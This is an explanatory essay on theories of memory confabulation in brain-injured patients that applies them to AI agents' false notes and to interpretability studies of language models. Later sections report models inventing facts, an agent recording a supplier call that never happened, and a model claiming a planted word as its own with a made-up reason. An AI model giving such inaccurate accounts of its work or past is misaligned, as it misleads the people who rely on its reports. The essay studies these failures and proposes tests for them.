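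Why deliberate evaluation doesn't correct the false memory is less obvious. HW knew that he had four grown children, which should have made him doubt a four-month marriage. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017), a clinical trial report, offers an explanation. People start checking deliberately when memories compete and leave them uncertain. If the first memory simply feels right, the patient never begins a check that he might be able to carry out. On this view, a single early fault can disable both checks. The patients in the trial improved within three weeks, which the report argues is too fast for a brain to rebuild a checking process that injury had destroyed.

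### Searching for Queen Victoria

If the fault is in searching and checking, patients should confabulate about history as readily as about their own lives, provided that the questions require equally hard searches. But patients who took Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery confabulated most about personal episodes. Moscovitch replied that the questions were not equally demanding. At least 12 of the 15 episode questions in an early version involved time, compared with only three of the general-knowledge questions. More than half of the general-knowledge questions also needed only a word or a sentence in reply, whereas the episode questions called for a story.

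He tried to make the two kinds of question equally demanding by using single cue words for both. For each of 12 words, such as "letter" or "lonely", people had to describe a specific event from their own lives. For another 12, such as "battle" or "explorer", they had to describe a historical event from before they were born. A detailed answer that included a time earned three points, so the maximum for each set was 36. If someone gave no answer or too little detail, the examiner prompted for more.

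| Group | Own life, unprompted | Own life, prompted | History, unprompted | History, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| Amnesic patients who did not confabulate | 24.7 | 31.4 | 21.6 | 31.2 |
| Confabulating patients | 12.2 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| One patient with dorsolateral damage | 15.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The amnesic patients did as well as healthy people on the test, although their memories were at least as poor as the confabulators'. The confabulating patients found it hard to produce anything unprompted, and about half of what they produced was confabulation, on both versions of the test. Given the cue "queen", one patient answered "Victoria", and when pressed he explained that Canada had named a holiday after her because one day she didn't want to go to school. Victoria Day actually marks her birthday. With prompts, the confabulators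 recalled their own lives nearly as well as healthy people did, which suggests that they had the memories but needed help finding them. They still did much worse on history, but that average comes from only two patients.

Another confabulating patient couldn't answer any of the cues. She also confabulated least in daily life, which is what we would expect if patients have to retrieve something before they can confabulate.

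The patient in the last row had damage to the right dorsolateral cortex. She gave fewer and less detailed answers than healthy people but hardly ever confabulated. Moscovitch therefore suggested that the dorsolateral cortex starts the search and that the ventromedial cortex does more of the checking. One patient is weak evidence, but later work gives the idea some support. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, describe a study in which patients with ventromedial damage could recount a single moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people, while patients with temporal lobe damage could not. Damage near the proposed site of the check can therefore spare the ability to produce vivid detail. In another study, however, patients with ventromedial damage had trouble recounting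 whole events.

Moscovitch also expected patients to be reliable about things that need no search. HW correctly said he couldn't repair a typewriter or a camera but could change a tyre, and he stuck to this when the examiner suggested otherwise. In another informal test, a patient had to locate places in Toronto. He placed the familiar landmarks correctly and admitted he didn't know the unfamiliar ones, but he confabulated about places he half recognised.

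The Toronto answers may explain why most of Nahum's patients, who confabulated about their own lives, did not fill the gap when asked who Princess Lolita was. The invented name probably brought nothing to mind, so they had no false memory to accept. A partial memory is more likely to lead to confabulation than a complete blank, because the failed check can let it through.

### Fairy tales and Bible stories

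Gilboa, Alain and colleagues tested the account directly in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations* (2006). They compared four confabulating patients with eight ACoA patients who were not confabulating at the time and a total of 16 healthy people. The first experiment examined a rival theory, Schnider's reality filtering, and the second and third examined searching and checking.

In Experiment 2, people retold well-known fairy tales and Bible stories. These stories avoid two problems with personal memories, because the experimenters know the correct version without asking a relative and the patients learned the stories long before they fell ill.

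All the groups got details wrong, as most people would when telling a fairy tale from memory. But the confabulators also merged one story with another or added inventions of their own, which almost nobody else did. One of Moscovitch's earlier patients had done this when given the cue word "assassination". He described a contest between David and Goliath, involving Jesus, to see whether a person could shoot as straight with a rifle as with a slingshot, and said that Goliath died by accident during the match.

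The patient evidently retrieved real pieces of the story, since David did fight Goliath with a slingshot and Goliath did die. A healthy person might also think briefly of Jesus while searching for a Bible story, or of a rifle while thinking about marksmanship, but would drop either thought without noticing. We can't tell from the retelling alone whether the patient searched badly, checked badly or both, because he had to find the material himself.

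In Experiment 3, the experimenters removed most of the search by supplying events for people to accept or reject. People also rated how confident they were. Only the confabulating patients accepted implausible events, and they did so with high confidence. A slow search is unlikely to explain this, because the event was already in front of the patient. The high confidence also suggests that the patients weren't merely guessing or being polite to the examiner, since they should then have been less sure.

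This result seems to conflict with an earlier argument for the same theory. In 1995 Moscovitch noted that most confabulating patients are very bad at recalling a list but score in the normal range when recognising items from it, and he took this as evidence of a faulty search. If their check on retrieved memories is broken, they should fail at recognition too. They probably pass because ordinary recognition tests require little checking. A word seen ten minutes ago is a strong cue to its own memory trace, while a new word brings back little. But a false event related to a familiar story brings back plenty of real material, and the patient has to notice the mismatch.

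In 1990, Delbecq-Derouesné and colleagues described a patient with the opposite pattern. He recalled a normal number of correct items, mixed with many false ones, and on recognition tests he accepted many items he had never seen. Moscovitch suggested that this patient's memory search worked but his check on the retrieved memories did not. Moscovitch admitted that he came up with this explanation after the fact, but the results of Experiment 3 make it more believable.

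### Necessary and sufficient?

Gilboa's team concluded that a failure of the early check is both necessary and sufficient for confabulation. Other faults in searching for memories or deliberately evaluating them might make the confabulation worse or change its content.

That is a lot to claim from four patients. The small sample is not a serious problem for the weaker claim that the groups differ. If exactly four of the 12 ACoA patients accepted implausible events and those four were the confabulators, luck would produce such a perfect match only once in 495 tries. But suppose a fraction $p$ of all confabulating patients have a faulty early check. The chance that four patients picked at random all have it is $p^4$, which exceeds 5% as long as $p$ is above about 0.47. A perfect result in four patients is therefore compatible with a working early check in half of all confabulators. Sufficiency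 is only a little safer. If none of the eight other patients had the fault, it could still be present in almost a third of such patients, since

$$(1 - 0.31)^8 \approx 0.05$$

The choice of controls also complicates the comparison of brain scans. Some of the eight controls had confabulated soon after their haemorrhage and stopped before Gilboa's team tested them. This helps the behavioural experiments, because it ties the strange errors to patients who were confabulating at the time. But the four confabulators' scans linked confabulation to damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. Dead brain tissue does not grow back, so a recovered patient's scan still shows the damage that once went with confabulation. If a patient can stop confabulating while the damage remains, its location can't fully explain who confabulates.

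Recovery supports the idea that the check is separate from memory. Kopelman's 47-year-old secretary confabulated profusely when she entered hospital and stopped within a month, yet her memory was still severely impaired when he examined her three months later. A schoolteacher who fell ill in West Africa no longer produced spontaneous confabulations when Kopelman's team saw him seven years later, though he had a memory index of 69 and an IQ of 129. Better memory can't be the main reason these patients stopped confabulating.

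A scan of Kopelman's whisky drinker, C, showed the kind of frontal damage that the account predicts. The grooves on the surface of his frontal lobes and the fluid-filled spaces beneath them had widened, which are signs that tissue has shrunk. C also did very badly, as people with frontal damage often do, on tests of listing words that begin with a given letter and sorting cards by changing rules. Kopelman attributes the severity and persistence of C's confabulation to the shrinkage. The case is consistent with a failed early check, but C also had severe amnesia, and none of his tests measured how right a memory felt to him.

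Two comparison patients in the same article show that damage to a single system may not be enough to cause confabulation. Patient D had damage to both temporal lobes and none to the frontal lobes, while E had large areas of dead tissue on the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes and none in the temporal lobes. Neither confabulated. E's case counts against the claim that frontal damage alone is sufficient, although the medial frontal region is large and the damage may have missed the critical part. Both patients fit what Psychiatric Times calls the "dual-lesion" hypothesis, which says that confabulation requires both frontal damage and amnesia. Moscovitch himself allowed in 1995 that some memory disorder may be a prerequisite. If he was right, a failed check is not sufficient, because a person with a good memory rarely retrieves anything false enough to need rejecting.

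### Patients with healthy frontal lobes

Patients who confabulate without frontal damage are evidence against the claim that confabulation requires such damage. Kopelman's earlier patient AB confabulated floridly for weeks, but her brain scans showed no change until five months after she entered hospital, when two tumours appeared at the back of her brain. The tumours did not affect her confabulation. *Confabulation as a Presenting Symptom of Bilateral Thalamic Venous Congestion* describes a 65-year-old security guard who had been well the day before he collapsed. An abnormal connection between blood vessels had made both his thalami swell. *Spontaneous Confabulation in Bilateral Anterior Temporal Lobe Deficits* describes a patient with a problem at the front of the temporal lobes, whose planning and other executive functions were largely normal.

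A normal scan doesn't prove that the frontal lobes were working, because a region can fail when damage elsewhere cuts off its input. As McCormick and colleagues point out, the thalamus receives direct input from both the hippocampus and the ventromedial cortex, so swelling there could plausibly disturb the check. But almost everything in the brain connects to everything else, so if damage to any connected region counts as support for the account, no patient could be evidence against it.

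*Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* (2024) examined 25 lesion sites from published cases of spontaneous confabulation, using scans of 1,000 people to find which other brain regions are active in step with each site. It compared these with 53 lesions that had caused amnesia, 32 that had caused delusions and 135 that had caused assorted other symptoms. The 25 sites were scattered across the brain, but all were connected to the mammillary bodies, a usual site of damage in Korsakoff syndrome. This connection was stronger for the confabulation lesions than for those that had caused delusions or the assorted symptoms. The confabulation lesions were also more strongly connected to the orbitofrontal cortex than the amnesia lesions were.

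This partly reconciles Dalla Barba and La Corte's list of more than 20 brain areas with the frontal account, because lesions almost anywhere can disturb the same network. But the one region that all 25 sites had in common belongs to the memory circuit, and the orbitofrontal cortex emerged only in the comparison with amnesia. The pattern fits a combination of poor memory and poor checking at least as well as it fits a failed check alone. It also can't show what the orbitofrontal cortex does, and Schnider places his rival filter there too.

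Schnider also objects to frontal explanations in general, because his patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on tests of executive function than equally amnesic patients who didn't confabulate. This is good evidence that confabulation doesn't come from poor planning or poor deliberate reasoning. It is weaker evidence against Gilboa's version, because standard executive tests measure slow, deliberate thinking and depend mostly on the outer surface of the frontal lobes. A patient could pass all of them and still have a faulty feeling of rightness.

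The necessity claim is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about a function. Most patients who act on false memories probably have some failure of an early check, whatever part of the brain is damaged. The claim that the damage must be in one particular place in the frontal lobes looks too strong.

### More checking, or less

If the early check is a general one, it should also fail on knowledge unrelated to the patient's own life. Irene Kan and colleagues tested this in *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), using semantic illusions. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many healthy people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Confabulating patients fell for such questions more often than the comparison participants did. When someone who knows about Noah still answers "two", they have accepted a close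 match rather than filled a gap in their knowledge.

In *Divided attention during retrieval suppresses false recognition in confabulation* (2009), Ciaramelli, Ghetti and Borsotti found that confabulating patients falsely recognised fewer items when they had to do a second task during a recognition test. This is the most surprising evidence, because a distraction should leave less attention for careful checking, so one would expect more mistakes.

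One possible explanation is that patients with no second task use their spare attention to elaborate on each new item. They think of related things and mistake the feeling this produces for recognition. A second task interrupts this process. If so, the patients did not lack mental effort, and telling them to think harder about each item could lead to more errors. The result also suggests that their deliberate evaluation prevented few errors, as one would expect if it starts only when something feels wrong.

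Studies of healthy brains offer weaker support. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, researchers scanned people who judged whether they had seen an item or only imagined it. Those who more often mistook imagined items for ones they had seen had less activity at the rear of the lower inner frontal cortex, close to the damage that is thought to cause confabulation on this account. The researchers suggest that this activity may reflect a feeling of rightness, but a correlation across people isn't enough to establish that.

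Balshin-Rosenberg, Ghosh and Gilboa (2024), in *It's not a lie ... If you believe it*, analysed the stories that patients told about their own lives and reported that those who confabulate tend to be over-confident. This extends Experiment 3's finding of high confidence from judgements about supplied events to free storytelling. It leaves open whether a faulty check makes these patients over-confident or whether they were already over-confident.

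### Telling errors in an agent's notes

The account separates producing a memory from checking it. HW gave his eldest son's name and roughly the right age while insisting that he had been married for four months. The separation could be greater still in a language model, because it is best at producing fluent, specific text. Details such as the supplier's name, the day of the call and the exact discount are not evidence that the agent compared its note with anything before writing it, though readers naturally trust a note that includes them.

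The kind of error may be more informative. In Gilboa's experiment, everybody got details of the stories wrong, so those errors could not distinguish the patients with a failed check. A wrong date, a rounded number or a missing email would be the equivalent in an agent's notes, and any summary of a long history will contain some of these. It is more worrying if the notes credit one supplier with a discount that another offered, or put an event from an earlier job into the current one. These errors are comparable to the example of David, Goliath and the rifle. An impossible entry, such as a handshake at the supplier's office, would be even more worrying.

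In the bizarre version of the missing Wednesday, the claim about the minister at the data centre would therefore be a useful warning. If a claim that odd got into the summary, probably nothing was checking the ordinary claims either, so the manager should look up tables 5 and 6 in the execution record.

An experimenter could look for such failures with a version of Experiment 3. The agent would receive a list of supposed events from its own job, some real, some false but plausible, and some impossible, and would accept or reject each one and state its confidence. The test would need a control, since nobody knows in advance which errors are ordinary for a language model. The same model could be its own control, taking the test once with only its notes and once with the full execution record in context. Errors it makes in both conditions can't be due to missing history.

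A good score on the impossible events would be less reassuring in a model than in a patient. A model could reject the handshake simply because agents don't shake hands, without consulting its notes or the record. If it checked only whether events were plausible, it would still accept an invented account of a routine Wednesday.

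## Rival explanations in time, source and present reality

On the strategic retrieval account, patients confabulate because they fail to notice that a memory is wrong. But the memories they act on are often accurate. The dentist who kept leaving hospital had treated people at his clinic, and the 58-year-old woman who wanted to feed her baby had fed one about thirty years earlier. Either could have checked the memory against the past and found no error. Armin Schnider based his theory on the mistake they did make, which was to treat an old memory as current.

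### A picture from the previous run

Schnider calls the missing process reality filtering. In it, the brain quickly marks a memory as not belonging to the present situation. His group measures this with a picture task. In the version Nahum and colleagues used, people watch a long series of simple line drawings, forty of which repeat earlier ones, and say when they see a repeat. People can easily do this first run on familiarity alone, because any drawing that looks familiar must be a repeat.

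The second run comes 45 to 60 minutes later and shows the same drawings in a different order. People have to ignore the first run and point out only the drawings that repeat within the second. When a drawing of a kettle first appears in this run, it looks familiar, but the correct answer is no.

Healthy people do this with little effort and almost no errors. Schnider reports that his group found it very hard to design a version that would cause them to make mistakes. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate do about as well as in the first run, but patients who act on their confabulations start saying yes to drawings like the kettle.

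The temporal confusion score measures the change. If $F$ is the number of false positives (wrong yes answers) and $H$ the number of hits (repeats correctly spotted), then

$$\text{temporal confusion} = \frac{F_2}{H_2} - \frac{F_1}{H_1}$$

where the subscripts give the run. Subtracting the first run removes any general tendency to say yes. In the group's early studies, patients who acted on their confabulations scored 0.3 or more, and everyone else scored less. Nahum and colleagues later found averages of 0.52 for such patients and 0.18 for other amnesic patients.

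Patients might fail the second run because they store it so weakly that older memories override it, or because they store it well enough but fail to suppress the older memories. In 1999 Schnider and Radek Ptak tried to separate these possibilities with four runs in a row. Weak storage should reduce hits, while failed suppression should increase false positives. Both groups of amnesic patients had fewer hits than healthy people, to about the same degree, but only the confabulating patients produced more false positives with each run.

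Schnider concludes that the filter produces a signal when a memory does not belong to the present, and that a memory without the signal counts as current. Someone with a broken filter will therefore act sensibly whenever the memory that comes to mind fits the present. This may be why such patients can seem quite normal until they act on a memory that doesn't fit, for example by getting up to go to work.

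### A fifth of a second

Schnider's group also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of healthy people during a similar task. In the first run, new and repeated pictures produced different responses after about 400–600 milliseconds, mainly towards the back of the head. In the second run, a difference appeared much sooner, at 200–300 milliseconds. Every kind of picture then produced a negative voltage over the front of the head, except for pictures making their first appearance in that run, which are the ones confabulating patients get wrong.

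According to Schnider, the brain sorts a memory as current or not before the person recognises what the memory is about. That would explain why it is so hard to talk patients out of their beliefs, since a thought already seems like present fact by the time they are aware of it.

Dalla Barba and La Corte find it hard to see how anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in so short a time. This partly misses the point, since the filter only has to sort the memory, not verify it, but it does expose a weakness. In the experiments, a picture appears on a screen at a known moment and is identical to the one from the previous run, whereas a memory of a dinner builds up gradually, and it isn't clear when the 200 milliseconds would start. Schnider himself lists as an open question what makes a real-life memory, with its mix of sights, sounds and touch, count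 as belonging to the present.

They also object that the runs are minutes apart, whereas patients confabulate about events from much longer ago. This matters less, because a test can measure a fault without reproducing its timescale. In Nahum's study, patients with higher temporal confusion scores could answer fewer of the 20 orientation questions (a correlation of −0.80).

The recordings are also evidence about the feeling of rightness, the other candidate for a fast check. When healthy people notice that a picture only resembles one they have seen, their brains also produce a signal at 200–300 milliseconds, but with the opposite polarity. The brain therefore seems to make two quick judgements, one about whether a memory matches the past and one about whether it applies now. Schnider accepts that some patients may have lost both.

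### Expectations that no longer come true

Mrs. B left her therapy sessions to see patients, found none, and later left again for the same reason. An animal that has learned to expect food after a cue normally stops responding to the cue once the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. Monkeys with damage to the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex are bad at extinction, and this area has many cells that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider proposes that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as out of date.

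Nahum and colleagues, from his group, tested this by repeatedly showing patients the same two faces and asking them to predict which one would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for four to six correct choices and then failed to appear, which meant that it had moved to the other face. Patients who acted on their confabulations chose the old face again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients.

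This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because the task has nothing to do with the patient's life and leaves no gap to fill with a story. It also separated the two groups better than the picture task did. The study's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen patient who acted on confabulations would make more of these errors than a randomly chosen patient from the other group about 94% of the time, and would have a higher temporal confusion score 88% of the time. The face task also works for patients whose amnesia is so severe that they take in nothing from the first run of pictures.

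There are reasons for caution, however. Ten of the 29 patients had already taken part in the group's earlier study of extinction, so the result only partly counts as new confirmation. The patients who acted on confabulations also made more of the opposite error, giving up on a face that had just been right. That difference was smaller, but it suggests some of them had trouble with the task in general. The man who believed he was a spy also did badly on both tests, although nobody could show that he acted on his beliefs.

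Schnider doesn't claim to explain every confabulation. In Nahum's study, the best predictor of false answers to Dalla Barba's questions was how much patients slowed down when alternating between numbers and letters. The temporal confusion score added nothing to that prediction.

### The overlap in Gilboa's patients

Gilboa, Alain and colleagues used the picture task in Experiment 1 of their 2006 study, before the experiments with fairy tales and Bible stories. Their four confabulating patients averaged 7.25 false positives and 34.25 hits in the first run, and 26.50 false positives and 29.75 hits in the second. From these averages, the temporal confusion score is

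$$\frac{26.50}{29.75} - \frac{7.25}{34.25} \approx 0.89 - 0.21 = 0.68$$

The paper gives 0.66 because it averages the patients' individual scores. Calculated from the group averages, the score was 0.13 for healthy people and 0.49 for the ACoA patients who were not confabulating.

The confabulating patients did mix up the runs, as Schnider would expect. But the patients who were not confabulating scored 0.49, far above his cut-off of 0.3 and almost as high as the average for Nahum's patients who acted on their confabulations. If someone can fail the filter test this badly and still know what is going on around them, a faulty filter can't be enough to cause confabulation. The fault might simply be a common result of damage from an ACoA rupture. Some of the non-confabulating patients had confabulated earlier and then stopped, which further weakens the theory, because in Schnider's own patients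 the filter recovered when the confabulation ended.

Schnider replies that his studies compared patients with equally severe amnesia. He concedes that the task may not predict much if researchers choose patients by a single cause of brain damage, regardless of how severe their other problems are. The way the score is calculated gives his reply some support. Twenty false positives add 0.5 to the score of a patient with 40 hits, but 1.0 to the score of a patient with 20, so poor memory for the pictures can inflate the score. Very poor memory can also lower it, since a patient who has completely forgotten the first run can't confuse it with the second. Comparing patients with different degrees of amnesia therefore mixes the effects of memory with those of filtering.

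The same reasoning counts against some of Schnider's evidence. All of Nahum's patients had severe amnesia, but those who acted on their confabulations recalled fewer words after a delay than the others. However, the two groups were about equally good at recognising pictures in the first run, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.52 and 0.18.

A patient's strategy can also distort the score. One man was so wary of the second run that he said no to every picture. He showed the usual confusion only when the examiners retested him and told him that correct yes answers would count too.

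The kind of confabulation that Schnider studies also occurs without a burst aneurysm. In 2010 Nahum, Schnider and others described a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain areas that support memory. She searched desperately for her files because she was convinced that she was expected in court. But her case doesn't explain why Gilboa's other patients did not confabulate. A fairer test would compare confabulating and non-confabulating ACoA patients with equally poor memories, and give them all the picture task, the faces and the stories.

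### Losing one's place in time

Gianfranco Dalla Barba starts from a different observation, that confabulating patients tend to be wrong about their past, present and future at once. He and La Corte attribute this to a fault in what they call temporal consciousness, the ability to remember one's own past, be oriented in the present and foresee one's own future.

Dalla Barba and La Corte use a pen to illustrate the idea. A woman can think of it as the pen she bought last week and will use this afternoon to sign a cheque, or simply as a pen. Temporal consciousness normally deals with unique objects and events, while general knowledge deals with kinds of things. On their theory, the traces that events leave in the brain have no dates and are not marked as memories of events. A trace becomes a memory of last night, for example, only when temporal consciousness assigns it to that time.

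They think this ability still works in confabulating patients, but with the wrong material, so patients report a habit as something they did yesterday evening or will do tomorrow morning. Many of these patients can still suggest what the next big medical breakthrough might be, because that question is not about their own lives.

The theory explains false plans as easily as false memories, which is an advantage over accounts that begin with a faulty search of the past. Schnider's filter can also explain both, since any thought that escapes it will seem to apply now. The two theories differ mainly in what they expect patients to confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte expect habits above all, whereas a broken filter should let through a single old event just as readily.

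They locate temporal consciousness in the hippocampus, which would explain why they know of no confabulating patient who had lost both hippocampi. They argue that a patient can confabulate only with at least part of one hippocampus intact and damage to some area connected to it. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions, and 28 other patients whose hippocampi were normal.

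Schnider disagrees. In his experience, hippocampal damage is often absent in these patients but can also be as severe as it gets, and he cites the lawyer with encephalitis. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that the inflammation was pronounced in her left hippocampus but only mild in her right. They also point out that nobody documented complete damage to both hippocampi in a 1973 case of a confabulating patient whose limbic lobe was reportedly destroyed.

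These answers save the claim but also weaken it. "At least partly preserved, on at least one side" describes nearly everyone with brain damage, so it says little about why a particular patient confabulates. It also leaves very few people who could prove the claim wrong. Ten of Nahum's 29 amnesic patients acted on their confabulations. If patients with no hippocampus at all did so equally often, the chance of finding no such case among seven of them would still be

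$$\left(\frac{19}{29}\right)^7 \approx 0.05$$

To their credit, Dalla Barba and La Corte list observations that would refute their theory, such as patients who confabulate about their past but not their future. In 2013 Schnider's group described roughly the opposite, a patient with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome who confabulated only about the future. This case isn't on their list, but it is awkward for a theory in which one faculty covers both past and future.

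A disorder of temporal consciousness might also affect the sense of time itself, and patients who confuse reality are bad at telling apart short, overlapping intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds. But people with damage to the basal ganglia or cerebellum have similar difficulties and don't confuse reality, so Schnider leaves open what the finding means.

Dalla Barba and La Corte object more generally to monitoring theories, in which they include reality filtering. They think such theories put a little person inside the frontal lobes who inspects each memory and lets only the true ones into consciousness. This is a fair challenge to the strategic retrieval account, which needs to explain how the brain produces a feeling of rightness without already knowing the answer. It is less of a problem for Schnider's reality filtering, because a cell that fires when a reward fails to arrive doesn't have to understand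 anything. Dalla Barba and La Corte's own theory has a similar gap. They suggest that damaged frontal areas send "distorted information" to the hippocampus, but they don't explain how it becomes distorted.

### Events and thoughts about events

Marcia Johnson and her colleagues proposed that patients lose track of where their memories come from. Source monitoring means working out a memory's origin, for example whether a friend told you something or you read it. Psychiatric Times uses the term interchangeably with reality monitoring, which more narrowly means distinguishing memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Mrs. B might have imagined a visit from her mother and brother and later remembered it as real.

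Johnson's own results count against this theory as a full explanation. In 1997 she and two colleagues found that a confabulating patient was no worse at identifying sources than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. That is only one patient, although Schnider mentions similar unpublished findings of his own. The theory also does little to explain the case of the dentist, whose patients were real.

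The source-monitoring explanation works better for confabulating patients who remember doing things they have only talked about. Schnider explains these cases differently. He thinks the brain stores thoughts again after they occur, and that a thought never marked as unreal goes back into memory as an event. On his view, the broken filter could cause poor source monitoring.

### Sorting an agent's false notes

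Any of these theories can explain the dentist's case if stretched a little. He may have failed to mark an old memory as old, or mistaken a routine for an appointment that afternoon, or imagined his patients in the waiting room and later remembered this as something he had heard. Nobody can find out which of these happened, but it is often possible to trace an agent's false note to its source in the earlier notes and the execution record.

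The false line in the supplier example, "Spoke with supplier Tuesday, agreed on 4% discount," could have arisen in at least four different ways.

| What the earlier notes and the record contain | Kind of error | Theory that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| A real call on a Tuesday last year, with a 4% discount on an earlier contract | An old true entry treated as current | Reality filtering |
| A call almost every Tuesday, usually ending in a 4% discount, but no call this week | A routine reported as a single event | Temporal consciousness |
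| A plan to call on Tuesday and ask for 4% | A plan recorded as done | Source monitoring |
| No call, plan or discount anywhere | An event with no basis | None of these three |

The strategic retrieval account has no row of its own because a failed check could allow any of these errors. It is the only one of the four theories that explains much about the last row, and even there it explains why the agent kept the line but not where the line came from.

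These are predictions, not findings about how agents behave. A language model has no hippocampus, and an agent could make all four errors for reasons unrelated to the brain. The theories are useful here because each suggests conditions under which an error should become more common.

Old entries should cause the most trouble when one job closely resembles another, as when an agent negotiates with the same supplier every quarter. In healthy people, the filter's electrical signal was much clearer when the pictures in the two runs were identical than when they were only similar. Schnider suspects that the filter works hardest when the present closely resembles the past.

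An experimenter could even borrow the picture task. Suppose an agent asks 40 suppliers for prices and 20 of them reply. It keeps its dated notes and later approaches the same 40 about a new contract, and this time a different 20 reply. After each job, the experimenter goes through the list and asks whether each supplier has replied in the current job. If the agent has 20 hits both times but its false positives rise from 1 to 9, its temporal confusion score is

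$$\frac{9}{20} - \frac{1}{20} = 0.4$$

A rise like this would suggest that the old notes were causing the errors. If the agent already had nine false positives after the first job, it would have some other problem. The test only works if the notes are dated, because the agent can't tell from an undated note reading "supplier offers 4%" that the offer has expired. A person with a healthy brain would also assume the offer still stood.

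Routine errors should be more common when the notes record a regular pattern. An agent that has called the supplier on nine Tuesdays out of ten should invent a tenth call more often than one that has called on scattered days. Agents should mistake plans for events most often when the notes describe both in the same words. "Call with supplier Tuesday, 4%" could be an intention or a report, and an agent that reads it on Wednesday has to guess which.

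The last row needs the most care because a source is easy to miss. For example, if the agent's instructions contain a sample entry about a supplier and a discount, the false line may be a copy of it.

Raw counts of the four errors could also mislead. An agent's notes may contain a thousand plans and twenty expired offers. If the agent later reports ten of the plans as events and five of the offers as current, plans account for twice as many errors, but the agent mishandled 1% of the plans and 25% of the offers. Some notes will also fit two rows, such as a plan to call on Tuesday that the agent made only because it always calls on Tuesdays. To separate the two causes, the experimenter could delete the plan from the notes, run the agent again and see whether it still reports the call.

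## What checks a language model's account of its past

Tracing a false note to an old plan or an expired offer shows where its content came from, but not why the model did not reject it. A healthy person would usually have rejected the equivalent memory. A language model might have no such check and write whatever its context makes most likely. Researchers can investigate this more directly than neurologists can, because they can read a model's internal activity while it answers and change that activity partway through. They have found processes that resemble a check, but none that compares a note with what happened.

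### Refusing by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, when someone asks it about a person. They built a more readable approximation of the model from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as basketball or Texas. They worked out which features strengthen or weaken which others, then tested these findings by altering features in the real model.

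One question researchers used to test a language model was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about anyone of that name. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When asked the question in a chat, the same model wrote that it was sorry but could find no record of him.

The chat format makes refusal the default by activating a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

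When Lindsey's team boosted the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

The same circuit helps explain a mistake that the team did not induce. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, although the model did not know the answer. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

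This is good evidence that the circuit exists, but the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. The team had to change the features by much more than they normally vary to get these results, and boosting the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. Their method also gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes similar features in another model, a small open one from Google. When prompted in Arabic, that model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the mechanism worked the same way on this wrong answer as on correct ones. The features seem to indicate that a name is familiar, whether or not what the model has learned about it is true.

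### Recognition without recall

Haiku's circuit and the feeling of rightness both act before any deliberate reasoning, and partial information can cause errors in both. The Karpathy error is also much like the one Moscovitch's patient made when he confabulated about Toronto landmarks he half recognised.

The feeling of rightness concerns a memory that the person has already retrieved, whereas Haiku's circuit responds to the name in the question, before there is any answer to judge. That makes the circuit closer to Koriat's feeling of knowing. Once the name has switched off the refusal, nothing in the circuit checks the paper that the model then names.

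The circuit also fails in the opposite way to Schnider's filter, which lets old memories through when its signal is missing. Haiku refuses to answer unless a signal suppresses the refusal, so losing the signal would make it refuse too often. It invents things when the signal appears without the knowledge that should go with it.

An agent's notes may mention the same supplier dozens of times. Lindsey's team tested names that were familiar from training, so it is uncertain whether a name familiar only from the notes would have the same effect. If it does, a question about a missing call with that supplier would resemble the Karpathy question, which combined a familiar name with a missing fact. The agent would then admit ignorance less readily about that supplier than about a company it had never dealt with. It might respond differently to a request for a summary, which doesn't ask for any particular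 fact that it could decline to give.

### Words put in the model's mouth

Another check is whether the model wrote the words attributed to it. Developers can write the start of a model's reply and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can tell prefilled words from their own. The model read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model typically replied that it was an accident.

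The model might have reread the sentence and found "bread" an unlikely response to it. Or it might have used what it had computed about its answer before "bread" appeared. To find out, Lindsey added the pattern of activity that goes with the word "bread" to the model's activity while it was reading the sentence. The model then disowned the word less often. In some cases it claimed to have chosen "bread" on purpose and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. The text was the same, so the added activity must have made the difference.

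Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, Lindsey also planted a random other word, in case any disturbance would make the model more likely to agree. Planting the right word too late, during the question about the accident, did not have a similar effect. These controls are strong evidence that the model's judgment depends partly on activity from before the word appeared.

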